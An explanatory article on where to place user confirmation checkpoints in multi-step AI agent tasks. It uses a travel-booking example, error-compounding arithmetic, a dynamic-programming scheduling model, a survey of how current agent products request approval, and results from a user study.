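# Placing confirmation checkpoints in multi-step AI agent tasks

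## What a confirmation checkpoint is and what it is for

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or files. Each action, such as a click, a file edit, a message or a payment, is one step. A confirmation checkpoint is a planned point at which the agent stops until the user approves, corrects or refuses. The agent's designer has to decide where to put checkpoints. Too many can make using the agent as much work as doing the task by hand, but with too few, the user may not discover an early mistake until the agent has based the rest of its work on it or made a payment.

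Take a work trip. The user has a meeting in another city on the 5th, wants to fly out on the 4th, and leaves the booking to an agent. The agent might go through twelve steps:

1. Read the invitation and note the time and address of the meeting.
2. Check the user's calendar for conflicts.
3. Choose the travel dates.
4. Search for flights.
5. Select a flight.
6. Search for hotels near the meeting.
7. Select a hotel.
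8. Enter the traveller's details, including a passport number, on the booking pages.
9. Pay for the flight.
10. Pay for the hotel.
11. Put the trip in the calendar.
12. Email the itinerary to the host.

(In a real browser some of these lines would take several clicks, but the reasoning is the same if each counts as one step.)

Suppose that in step 3 the agent picks the 9th instead of the 4th. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error from a study in which eight people supervised commercial agents. In a travel-planning task, the agent's activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Mismatches between the listed action and the action on the screen were the most frequent error in that study.

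With per-step confirmation, the agent asks the user to confirm every step. A user who reads the screen catches the wrong date at once, and the agent repeats one step. But the user has to answer twelve questions, most of them about searches and selections that don't commit them to anything. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

Under end-only confirmation, the user first checks the work after step 12. By then the agent has paid for a flight and a hotel on the wrong dates and has told the host about them. Ten of the twelve steps must be redone, and two of those involve getting refunds.

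Intermediate confirmation means the user answers questions at selected points during the task as well as at the end. The agent could stop after step 5, before step 9, and when it has finished. The user then answers three questions. To correct the wrong date, the agent repeats three steps, and the user loses no money.

### Checking work and giving permission

The two midway stops in that last version have different purposes. The stop after step 5 is a correctness check on the work done so far. If it comes late, the agent has more to redo, but nothing is permanently lost. Where to put it depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long they take to fix.

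The stop before step 9 is a permission check, where the agent asks whether it may take a proposed action. The check has to come before the action, because asking after the airline has charged the card only notifies the user. Permission checks matter most before irreversible steps, meaning those that are impossible, or very difficult or expensive, to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or emailing the host.

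Better agents reduce the need for correctness checks much more than the need for permission, because an agent can carry out a step flawlessly without the user's consent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives an example that fits step 8. A product could block passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. However accurately the agent followed that rule, it would frustrate a user who wants a specialist travel service to have the number, and it would fail a user who never wants the number shared.

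One checkpoint can both obtain the user's consent and check the agent's work, if the request shows enough detail. A request to pay an airline a given amount lets the user refuse the payment, but if it leaves out the travel date, the user may well approve a ticket for the wrong date, the 9th. Even a fully detailed request before step 9 is a late check on correctness, since the agent has already taken five further steps using the wrong dates. A correctness check after step 5, however careful, does not count as consent to the payment, because the user has not yet seen the final price.

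### Why errors compound

The case for checking before the end rests on simple arithmetic. If every step depends on the ones before it, the whole task comes out right only when all the steps do, and the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If ten steps each succeed independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At 0.99 per step, it is about 90%. For the twelve-step trip, the figures are 28% and 89%.

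First mistakes also tend to come early, because a late step can only be the first to fail if every step before it succeeded. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, about 65 out of 100 ten-step runs fail, and in about 41 of those the first mistake falls within the first five steps. When a run fails, a user who checks only at the end will therefore usually find that much of the work depends on the mistake.

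The product formula is somewhat pessimistic. Zhou and colleagues use it in a model that counts everything after a mistake as wrong until the user steps in. In a real task, a typing error in the calendar entry (step 11) doesn't affect the flight booking, and an agent that rereads the booking page may notice the wrong date and fix it without help. The success rates of around 30% they cite on multi-step benchmarks also come from models that newer ones have long surpassed. But people give more reliable agents longer tasks. At 99.9% reliability per step, a task of 100 dependent steps succeeds about 90% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about 37%.

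### The costs that placement must balance

Each stop usually takes more of the user's time than the seconds spent reading the request, because it interrupts whatever else they were doing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a programmer who asks a coding agent to reorganise one module. The job can set off dozens of approval prompts, and the programmer has to leave their own work and return to it each time. People also scrutinise each request less as the prompts repeat, an effect known as approval fatigue.

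A checkpoint also makes the agent wait for the user's answer. This matters little while the user is at the screen, but many agents now run in the background on remote computers, where a question can go unanswered through a lunch break or a night. OpenAI argues on its alignment blog that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorisation of a trivial web request.

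When a user discovers a mistake late, however, they have to find the step that went wrong and explain the correction, and the agent has to repeat everything from that point, often with paid calls to a model.

A designer can measure all of these losses in minutes or money and so trade them against each other. Irreversible harm is hard to measure this way. Saving ten minutes on bookings does not make up for sending a passport number to a fraudulent site, yet a checkpoint schedule that minimises average time may allow a small chance of this unless someone has assigned that harm a value.

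### Horvitz's rule for a single decision

The problem is older than today's agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research, Horvitz asked when software should act on a user's behalf without being told to. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment from it, and then either opened the calendar and filled in the details, asked the user first, or did nothing.

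Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, that is, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action. Then

$$EU(\text{act}) = p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and the expressions for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. The program takes whichever option has the highest expected utility. If the only options are acting and doing nothing, they break even at a threshold probability

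$$p^* = \frac{c}{b + c}$$

where $b$ is what the user gains from a wanted action, compared with inaction, and $c$ is what the user loses from an unwanted one. Asking usually sits in between. It is less good than simply performing a wanted action, since it bothers the user, and less bad than performing an unwanted one. This produces two thresholds, with inaction below the lower one, action above the upper one, and a question in the range between.

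Suppose, using invented values on a scale from 0 to 1, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0.5 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8 in the same two cases, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below about 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 67%, and act if it is above 67%. If an unwanted action were worth 0, perhaps because it bought a ticket instead of opening a calendar, the upper threshold would rise to about 88%, because the program must be surer before acting without asking when the possible mistake is worse.

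Horvitz also let the values change with circumstances. For instance, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on other work, which again raises the threshold for acting. LookOut's users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

The rule is inadequate for a twelve-step trip because it handles only one decision at a time. Let $p$ be the probability that a step is right, and suppose it is 95% for every step. That is above the 88% threshold, so an agent applying the rule to each step separately would never ask. Yet the chance that all twelve steps are right is only about 54%. The rule does not account for the doubt that has built up since the user last looked, or for the later steps that an error would spoil.

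Checkpoints also affect each other's value. If the user has confirmed the flight after step 5, a correctness check after step 6 covers only one new step instead of six. A designer therefore has to choose the checkpoints as a set. Zhou and colleagues do this by treating confirmation as a scheduling problem and looking for the stops that minimise the user's expected time. Their model measures losses in seconds and assumes that the agent can redo any mistake, which suits correctness checks. Horvitz's rule is a more natural starting point for permission checks, because it concerns an action the program has yet to take and lets the designer set the harm of a bad action as high as needed.

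### How agent products ask in late 2026

Current products mostly stop to ask for permission. Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve individual operations during a run. Makers differ on which operations need approval, and the trip example makes the differences easy to see.

The agent in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, can use a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or similar commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. It would therefore stop before step 9 and again before step 10. Giving it permission to visit a website does not cancel these later requests. For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings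 that range from asking before anything, even reading, to allowing all supported actions. Each setting is a standing rule by which the user decides in advance whether to allow, be asked about or forbid a whole kind of action.

Google's agent in the Chrome browser starts with plan approval, in which the user approves the intended sequence of steps once before the work begins. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent then aims to ask before it submits a form, schedules an event or sends a message (steps 8, 11 and 12), and it may hand the final payments to the user. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* sets a broader rule for the company's Work agent, which stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system.

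Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes the user can choose from: a manual mode, in which Claude asks before each action; an automatic mode; and a mode with no approvals. In automatic mode, the default in the browser's newer side panel, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when needed. No mode permits purchases, so the user would have to do steps 9 and 10 personally. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now starts most interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends approval requests to the user by default but can use an automatic reviewer instead.

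Michael and Roesner tried five agents from these two companies in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, but OpenAI has since replaced that product with ChatGPT Work, according to its *ChatGPT agent* help page.

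Planned correctness checks are much harder to find. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine agent systems, the agents that paused did so because they lacked a password or payment details they needed to continue, not to ask whether the work so far was right. The browser guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still list no regular midway stop for checking correctness. OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser end by advising users to check the result before relying on it, which is end-only confirmation. A user who followed them would probably first see the wrong date from step 3 when asked to pay for the flight.

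## Calculating where checkpoints save the most time

To choose the best places for correctness checks, a designer needs to know what people do when they find that an agent has gone wrong, and how long each step takes. Zhou and colleagues used their eight-person study to learn what people do, then built a model that finds the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected time.

### How people repair an agent's mistakes

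Each participant supervised agents on five tasks, for a total of 40 trials. The agents booked travel, filled a shopping cart with pizza ingredients, turned invoices into a spreadsheet, edited an image and played the cooking video game Overcooked. On the first task, participants checked every step to get used to the agent. On the other four, they checked only the end result, thinking aloud as they judged whether the result was right and looked for the step that had gone wrong.

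Most of the time they went through the same four stages:

1. Confirm: they compared the final screenshot with the result they expected.
2. Diagnose: if something looked wrong, they skimmed the whole history and then went through it step by step from the beginning until they found the first mistake.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent replanned and repeated the work from that step to the end.

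All 40 trials reached the first stage, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

The exceptions included five trials in which participants missed an error. Two were hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as an error because the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, all Overcooked trials, participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself. Two people who knew Overcooked well went straight to the key moments of the game instead of searching step by step. In two of the invoice trials, participants downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves because the errors were small and nothing else depended on them.

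Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take over its screen at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look. With scheduled checkpoints, they would know.

### The expected time from one check to the next

In the model, a task has $N$ steps and step $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$. After the first mistake, every later state counts as wrong until the user steps in. Mistakes go undetected until the user checks, so the scheduling program can rely only on the last step the user verified, step $i$. It then selects a later step $j$ after which the agent will stop for the next check.

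Let $V(i)$ be the expected time still to come once the user has verified everything up to step $i$, if the program makes the best choice now and at every later point. If the next check comes after step $j$, the expected time is

$$T(i,j) = c_j + P(i,j)\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q(i,m)\left[\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right]$$

and $V(i)$ is the smallest value of $T(i,j)$ over all possible $j$.

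The first term, $c_j$, is the time the user spends confirming the state after step $j$, whether or not they find an error. $P(i,j)$ is the probability that every step from $i+1$ to $j$ has succeeded, which is the product of their success probabilities. In that case the user continues from step $j$, and the remaining time is $V(j)$.

The sum covers the cases in which a step has failed. $Q(i,m)$ is the probability that step $m$ is the first step after $i$ to fail. The expression in square brackets is the time that case takes. The user inspects each step from $i+1$ to $m$, at $d_k$ seconds per step, and takes $f_m$ seconds to tell the agent what to change. The agent then repeats steps $m$ to $j$, at $r_k$ seconds each. The last term is $V(m-1)$ because the user has verified only the steps before $m$. The repeated steps can fail again, so they need another check.

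For the trip, suppose the agent picks the wrong date in step 3 and stops for a check after step 5. Suppose also that confirmation takes 10 seconds, diagnosis takes 3 seconds per step and redoing takes 10 seconds per step. The user spends 10 seconds noticing that something is wrong and 9 seconds going through steps 1 to 3 to find the error. After the correction, the agent takes 30 seconds to repeat steps 3 to 5. The task then has two verified steps and ten to go.

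The formula does not count the time for the agent's first run of each step, since that is the same under every schedule. The program that solves the model also leaves out the correction time $f_m$, because the user has to explain each mistake once, whenever they discover it.

### Working backwards from the last step

The value of a check after step 5 depends on where the later checks will be, so the program works backward from the end of the task. Once the user has verified step $N$, the remaining time is zero, so $V(N)=0$. With one step left, the only option is to check after that step. With two left, the next check can come after either one, and the program has already computed the time remaining after each. It continues this way to the start of the task, storing the best next checkpoint for every starting point. This method, called dynamic programming, evaluates 78 pairs of $i$ and $j$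 for a twelve-step task, while trying every possible schedule would mean comparing 2,048.

A two-step task is small enough to do by hand. Take the same timings as before (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose a step, 10 to redo one) and a success rate of 0.9 per step. Suppose first that the user has already verified step 1. The agent runs step 2 and the user confirms it. With probability 0.1 it is wrong, and the user inspects it, the agent repeats it, and they are back where they started:

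$$V(1) = 10 + 0.1\,(3 + 10 + V(1))$$

$V(1)$ appears on both sides because a repeated step can fail again. Collecting the terms gives $V(1) = 11.3/0.9$, or about 12.6 seconds.

Now compare the two schedules from the start. If the user checks only after step 2, there is a 0.1 chance that step 1 was the first mistake, which costs one inspection and two repeated steps. There is a 0.09 chance that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, which costs two inspections and one repeated step:

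$$V(0) = 10 + 0.1\,(3 + 20 + V(0)) + 0.09\,(6 + 10 + 12.6)$$

This comes to about 16.5 seconds. If the user also checks after step 1, then

$$V(0) = 10 + 0.9 \times 12.6 + 0.1\,(3 + 10 + V(0))$$

which is about 25.1 seconds. The extra check costs 10 seconds every time and seldom finds anything, so the program leaves it out.

At a success rate of 50% per step, checking after each step becomes faster than confirming only at the end, taking 66.0 seconds on average instead of 67.5. The two schedules break even at a success rate of about 54% per step, so in a task this short, a midway check saves time only if the agent is very unreliable.

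The balance changes in longer tasks because more work can build on a mistake. For twelve equal steps, with the same timings and a success rate of 0.91, the recurrence places checks after steps 4, 8 and 12, with an expected 78 seconds of checking and repair. Confirming only at the end would take 116 seconds, and confirming after every step would take 147.

Checkpoints need not be evenly spaced when some steps are more reliable than others. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The best schedule has a check after step 2, where the unreliable stretch ends, and another after step 5. Its expected time is 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for confirming after every step and 9.7 for confirming only at the end.

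Toueg and Babaoğlu solved a closely related problem in 1983, in *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*. Their program is a chain of tasks, each with its own running time and probability of failure, and they used dynamic programming to choose where the computer should save its state. In the version of their model closest to the agent model, the computer detects a failure at the end of the task in which it happens and goes back to the last saved state. In the agent model, a mistake stays hidden until the next check. A person then finds the exact step where it happened, so the agent can keep the good work done before it.

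### A shortcut for equal steps

If all the steps are alike and errors are rare, a designer can get a good estimate without a program. The formula below simplifies the model and does not appear in Zhou and colleagues' paper.

Let $e$ be the error rate per step, and $c$, $d$ and $r$ the times for confirming, for diagnosing one step and for redoing one step. Suppose the user checks every $n$ steps. Each interval then costs $c$ for the confirmation. The chance of a mistake somewhere in it is about $ne$, and on average the mistake falls in the middle. The user therefore inspects about $n/2$ steps to reach it, and the agent repeats about $n/2$ steps after it. Dividing by $n$ gives the cost per step:

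$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{e\,n\,(d+r)}{2}$$

The first part falls as the interval grows and the second part rises. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{e\,(d+r)}}$$

(The user also has to confirm again after each correction, but that adds about the same amount per step for any $n$ and so doesn't move the optimum.)

With an error rate of 0.09 and the timings used above, $n^*$ is the square root of 20/1.17, or about 4.1 steps. This agrees with the full calculation for twelve steps.

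Because of the square root, the best interval between checks grows slowly as agents improve. An error rate of 1% gives an interval of about 12 steps, and 0.1% gives about 39. By this calculation, an agent with a 0.1% error rate should still stop about 25 times in a task of 1,000 dependent steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. With the timings used here, ten steps would be the best interval for an agent that gets about 1.5% of its steps wrong.

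The interval between checkpoints also doesn't need to be exact. If the designer makes it double or half the ideal length, the total time spent on checkpoints and redoing work rises by only a quarter. To be that far off, the designer would have to get the error rate wrong by a factor of four.

The formula has almost the same form as a rule from the age of mainframes. In computing, a checkpoint usually means a saved copy of a program's state, from which a long job can resume after a crash. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, asked in 1974 how often a computer should save, and found

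$$T_c = \sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f}$$

where $T_s$ is the time needed to save and $T_f$ the average time between failures. His example was an IBM installation that took 15 seconds to save and ran for an average of 14.72 hours between failures. Its best interval was about 21 minutes. Engineers have used the rule ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

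For an agent, confirmation takes the place of saving, and $1/e$ is the average number of steps between mistakes. Young assumed that the operator notices a failure at once, so the computer loses the work done between the last save and the crash. But an agent's mistake goes unnoticed until the next check, so the wasted work is what the agent does after the mistake and before that check. Both losses average half an interval, which is why there is a 2 under the square root.

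If the user can tell that something is wrong but not where, the agent has to repeat the whole interval, and the 2 drops out of the rule. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives this version and tests it on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous answer, and got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A computer program checked each segment without error and rejected any that contained a mistake. When a check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the intervals with the lowest total among those tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the researchers had predicted. This is good evidence that the arithmetic holds when a real model makes the mistakes, but the test used a flawless checker and did not involve interrupting a person.

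With an error rate of 0.09 and the same timings, checks and repairs take about 4.8 seconds per step if the user looks for the mistake, and 6 seconds if the agent repeats the interval. A faster search would help a little more. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied supercomputer errors that stay hidden until a test reveals them. They suggest a binary search that tests the middle saved state, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar search for people, using a log that groups steps into larger chunks. But even if diagnosis took no time, the best interval in the example would only lengthen from 4.1 steps to 4.7, because most of the loss comes from repeating work.

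### Simulated schedules

Zhou and colleagues ran their solver on a simulated 16-step image-editing task to see how the schedule responds to different conditions. They began by setting the success rate to 90% for the first five steps, 75% for the next four, and 95% for the last seven. The solver placed its checks closer together in the four least reliable steps.

They then gave all the steps the same success rate and varied it from 0.60 to 0.99. They report that the solver put a check after nearly every step at 0.70 or below. Above 0.80 the number of checks dropped quickly, and at 0.99 only the one at the end remained. The shortcut formula is consistent with the result at 0.99, where it gives an ideal interval of 12 steps, because in a 16-step task a second check would take more time than it saved. But with the timings the paper gives for this task, the recurrence as printed gives a check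 after only every second step at 0.70, not nearly every step. The simulation may have used other settings.

In another run, confirmation took longer as the task went on, from 5 seconds after the first step to 12.5 seconds after the last, and the checks moved further apart towards the end. Quicker diagnosis and quicker redoing also widened the gaps, as expected from the shortcut formula.

The last simulation compared the solver's schedules with random ones. In the random schedules, each step had a fixed probability of being followed by a check, and the researchers varied that probability so that the average number of checks ranged from about one per task to one after every step. They simulated each schedule 5,000 times, using the parameters of the three tasks from their 48-person experiment. In all three tasks, average completion time followed a U-shaped curve as the number of checks increased,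 because the agent had to repeat a lot of work when there were few checks and the user spent too long confirming when there were many. The solver's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one.

The difference was slight, and the best random schedules had the same number of checks as the solver's. Most of the saving therefore comes from getting the number of checks about right, and exact placement adds little when the steps are alike. Placement should matter more in a task with a stretch of error-prone steps. The simulation generated its errors from the model's assumptions, so it can't show whether the model describes real work.

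### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that every state is clearly right or wrong, but the hotel bookings showed that this is not always true. Users also change their minds about what they want. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research. Several changed the goal after seeing part of the result, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. One asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that this was good enough.

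Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, offer a model in which work can be partly right. The user has a result in mind that the agent knows only in part, as when someone asks for a report or a web page. The gap between the agent's work and the user's intention grows with each stage since the last review, and a review closes part of it. Later reviews take longer because there is more to read. Luo and Ding prove that, for a fixed number of reviews, the intervals between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter, so reviews are densest at the start. If all reviews take the same time, the intervals are equal to within one stage. This agrees quite well with Zhou and colleagues' model, in which checks also spread out towards the end when confirmation became slower.

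Luo and Ding tested their principle with language models as worker, reviewer and judge. In the first test, the worker built ten web pages in ten stages each, and the judge scored them out of 10. Pages averaged 7.74 with three early reviews (after stages 1, 3 and 6), 7.56 with three evenly spaced reviews, 6.58 with three late ones (after stages 7, 8 and 9), and 4.36 with none. The standard errors were 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the test doesn't show whether early reviews are better than evenly spaced ones, though late reviews do look worse. In a second test, on 40 literature summaries, every schedule with three reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06. For those summaries, almost the only argument for early reviews is that the reviewer has less to read.

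Another assumption is that a mistake spoils every step after it. When it doesn't, the agent repeats only the wrong step, which takes the same time no matter when the user finds the mistake. The time spent redoing work then drops out of the shortcut formula, and the best interval in the example grows from four steps to about nine. Real tasks, like the trip, can include both kinds of mistake.

Agents can also notice their own mistakes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system in which the working agent can ask to return to an earlier state when it recognises a failure, while a second process regularly reviews the run for problems the agent has missed. The error rate used to schedule checks should include only the mistakes that remain when the user looks. A designer who counts every mistake will schedule too many checks. But relying on self-correction without measuring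 it would be risky, as the three Overcooked trials show.

The weakest assumption seems to be that the user always recognises a wrong state. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve people finished agent runs and asked whether the answers were correct. Participants recognised wrong answers between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on how the run was displayed. The study was small and used different questions for each display, so the exact figures don't mean much, but they are far below 100%. Missing an error is especially harmful in Zhou and colleagues' model because once the user approves a state, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and never sends the user back to them.

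A check that misses a third of errors could justify either fewer checks, because each is worth less, or more, because a second look may catch what the first one missed. Zhao and colleagues calculate the benefit of repeating an imperfect check. If a checker accepts 35% of wrong results and all correct ones, each further independent check cuts the odds that an accepted result is wrong to 35% of what they were. People's checks are unlikely to be independent. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and it would probably seem just as reasonable the second time. Providing better evidence at each check may well help more than adding checks.

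The designer also has to know the success rates. Zhou and colleagues propose starting from benchmark results and updating them as the agent works, with a standard statistical method called Beta-Bernoulli updating. The program describes its belief about a step's success rate with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act like counts of past successes and failures. Its best estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

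Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$, and the solver uses the new estimate for the next schedule.

Suppose a benchmark gives a success rate of 91%, and the designer gives this the weight of 100 observations, so that $\alpha$ is 91 and $\beta$ is 9. If the agent then fails on 3 of the next 10 steps, the estimate falls only to 89%, and checks stay about four steps apart. If the benchmark counts for just 10 observations, the same failures lower the estimate to about 81% and shorten the interval to about three steps. A heavy starting weight makes the estimate slow to adjust when a website changes its layout, while a light one makes the schedule fluctuate after a few unlucky steps. Zhou and colleagues leave the choice of weight open.

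The method relies on the user to catch errors. When the user approves a wrong state, the program records successes, raises its estimate and moves the checks further apart. Over time, a careless reviewer would get fewer checks, and the agent's record would look better than it should.

An average error rate may still be good enough for choosing a checkpoint interval. Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply from one state of their arithmetic chains to another, but a forecast based on a single average was close. They predicted 24.4 model calls with checks every four steps and measured 24.2. An average is a poorer guide to how much human review an agent needs overall. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

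Finally, the model includes only time, and it weights a second of the agent's work the same as a second of the user's. A user who does other things while the agent repeats its steps loses little. If they lose nothing, the best interval in the example is again about nine steps, or longer if each check breaks their concentration.

The model also does not account for losses such as a non-refundable ticket. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the penalty for a mistake, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. The solver can easily handle a mandatory check, because a verified state splits the task into two parts that can be scheduled separately. In the trip, a mandatory check before the first payment would come after step 8. With twelve equal steps and a 0.91 success rate, the fastest schedule already has a check there, so requiring it would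 add no time.

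## Whether checking midway beats checking only at the end

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, and tasks with midway checks took 13.54% less time on average than tasks with confirmation only at the end. However, every task they compared contained a mistake, and they based the schedules on an agent that errs far more often than current agents do on short tasks.

### The experiment

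The agent was simulated by a web page that showed the words "Agent is working" and then prepared screenshots, one for each step, so luck didn't affect how accurate or fast the agent was. It filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 or cooked a dish in Overcooked in 16. To calculate the schedules, the researchers assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step for the three tasks, based on earlier runs of real agents. At those rates, an agent gets the whole task right about one time in three.

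The planted mistakes copied ones that real agents had made. The shopping agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, the image editor selected the wrong area and so couldn't remove an object, and the Overcooked player went to the tomatoes instead of the onions. To repair a mistake, participants marked the first bad step, and the agent redid the work from there.

Each participant did every kind of task twice in a row, once with the model's midway checks and once with end-only confirmation. The two trials had a mistake in the same place but different content, such as office supplies in one and fitness items in the other. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and of the two formats across participants. Mistakes came early, in the middle or late, except in the short shopping tasks, which had none in the middle. Each participant also did one trial with no mistake, so that they would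 not expect one every time.

Midway checks were faster in all three tasks. (The end-only times for the separate tasks are the midway times plus the published savings.)

| Task | End-only | With midway checks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 272.9 s | 225.3 s | 47.6 s (17.44%) |
| Image editing | 233.3 s | 215.9 s | 17.4 s (7.46%) |
| Overcooked | 313.5 s | 264.5 s | 49.0 s (15.64%) |
| All trials | 264.70 s | 228.86 s | 35.84 s (13.54%) |

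The Overcooked figures need some caution. The published test for that task implies 41 pairs of trials instead of 48, but its p-value and the overall averages better fit 20 to 25 pairs. The headline result doesn't depend on the number of pairs, since weighting the three tasks equally gives a saving of 38 seconds, or 13.9%.

### Why early mistakes matter most

Midway checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, they increased the time by 4.5%.

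The image-editing timings (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one) help explain this. The table below shows the time spent on checks and repairs in a 12-step run with one mistake, assuming the agent gets the step right the second time and the user then confirms again.

| Mistake in | End-only | Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 136 s | 76 s | 60 s |
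| Step 6 | 108 s | 76 s | 32 s |
| Step 11 | 73 s | 69 s | 4 s |
| No step | 10 s | 30 s | −20 s |

If an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of a twelve-step task, it has to repeat eleven steps if the user finds the mistake at the end, but only three if they find it after step 4. If the mistake is in step 11, the agent repeats steps 11 and 12 either way. Checking midway still leaves the user fewer steps to inspect, but that barely makes up for the two extra confirmations. The measured savings also shrank as mistakes came later, but more steeply than in this example.

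Across the experiment, midway checks cut diagnosis time by 17% and time spent redoing work by 22%. Each confirmation took 38% less time because participants only had to judge the most recent steps. Diagnosis averaged about 22 seconds per trial, so a 17% cut saves only about 4 seconds. Nearly all of the 36-second saving must therefore come from the agent repeating less work. Participants may even have spent more time checking overall, since they had more confirmations to answer.

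Participants still felt that diagnosis mattered. One said that with end-only confirmation they were confused "because I don't know which step to check".

In the survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred midway checks, 7 preferred end-only confirmation and 2 had no preference. Most agreed that midway checks saved time (71%) and made the work less of a burden (63%), and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. Some preferences depended on the task. For example, one participant wanted more checks for planning a trip but only a final one for adding groceries to a cart. Many others also considered shopping trivial, but agents often failed at it, so a schedule based on error rates can include more checks than users expect.

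### Conditions the experiment left out

The measured saving applies only to runs with a mistake. Each participant did only one trial without a mistake, so nobody compared the two formats on such runs, where a midway check can only add time. At the assumed success rate for image editing, 68% of runs contain a mistake. If midway checks save 17 seconds in those runs and add 20 seconds to the rest, the average saving is only about 5 seconds.

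The placement of the mistakes may have had the opposite effect. At 91% per step, about 46% of first mistakes in a 12-step task would fall in the first four steps, where midway checks help most. If the trials spread mistakes evenly over early, middle and late positions, their results understate the benefit somewhat.

The survey answers also come from people who had just seen the agent fail in six of seven trials. That success rate is lower than even the assumed ones, and it would make almost anyone want to check more often.

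Seven trials at the reported average of 247 seconds would take about 29 minutes, but sessions lasted about 15, so participants probably didn't sit through all of the agent's running time. Part of the time saved would then be waiting that they never experienced. The totals are still a fair comparison for an agent that works at the assumed speed. The answers about disruption are weaker evidence, because participants had no work of their own for the checks to interrupt.

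Participants tried only two formats, and neither was per-step confirmation or a few checks placed by common sense, such as one halfway through. The researchers chose end-only confirmation as the comparison because it was the usual practice. A sensible designer working without the model might have achieved much of the same saving, since random schedules with the right number of checks did nearly as well in simulation.

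The schedules were also well tuned to these users, because Zhou and colleagues estimated confirmation and inspection times from ten pilot participants and recalibrated them after every five to ten people in the main study. A new product would start with rougher estimates. The participants came from a university community, and 85% used language models at least weekly. They worked towards goals the researchers had set, so there was little doubt about what counted as a mistake.

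The tasks also involved no irreversible actions. The shopping agent only filled a cart, and the image editor could always try again. The experiment is therefore evidence about correctness checks, not about how often an agent should ask for permission.

### Progress updates without a question

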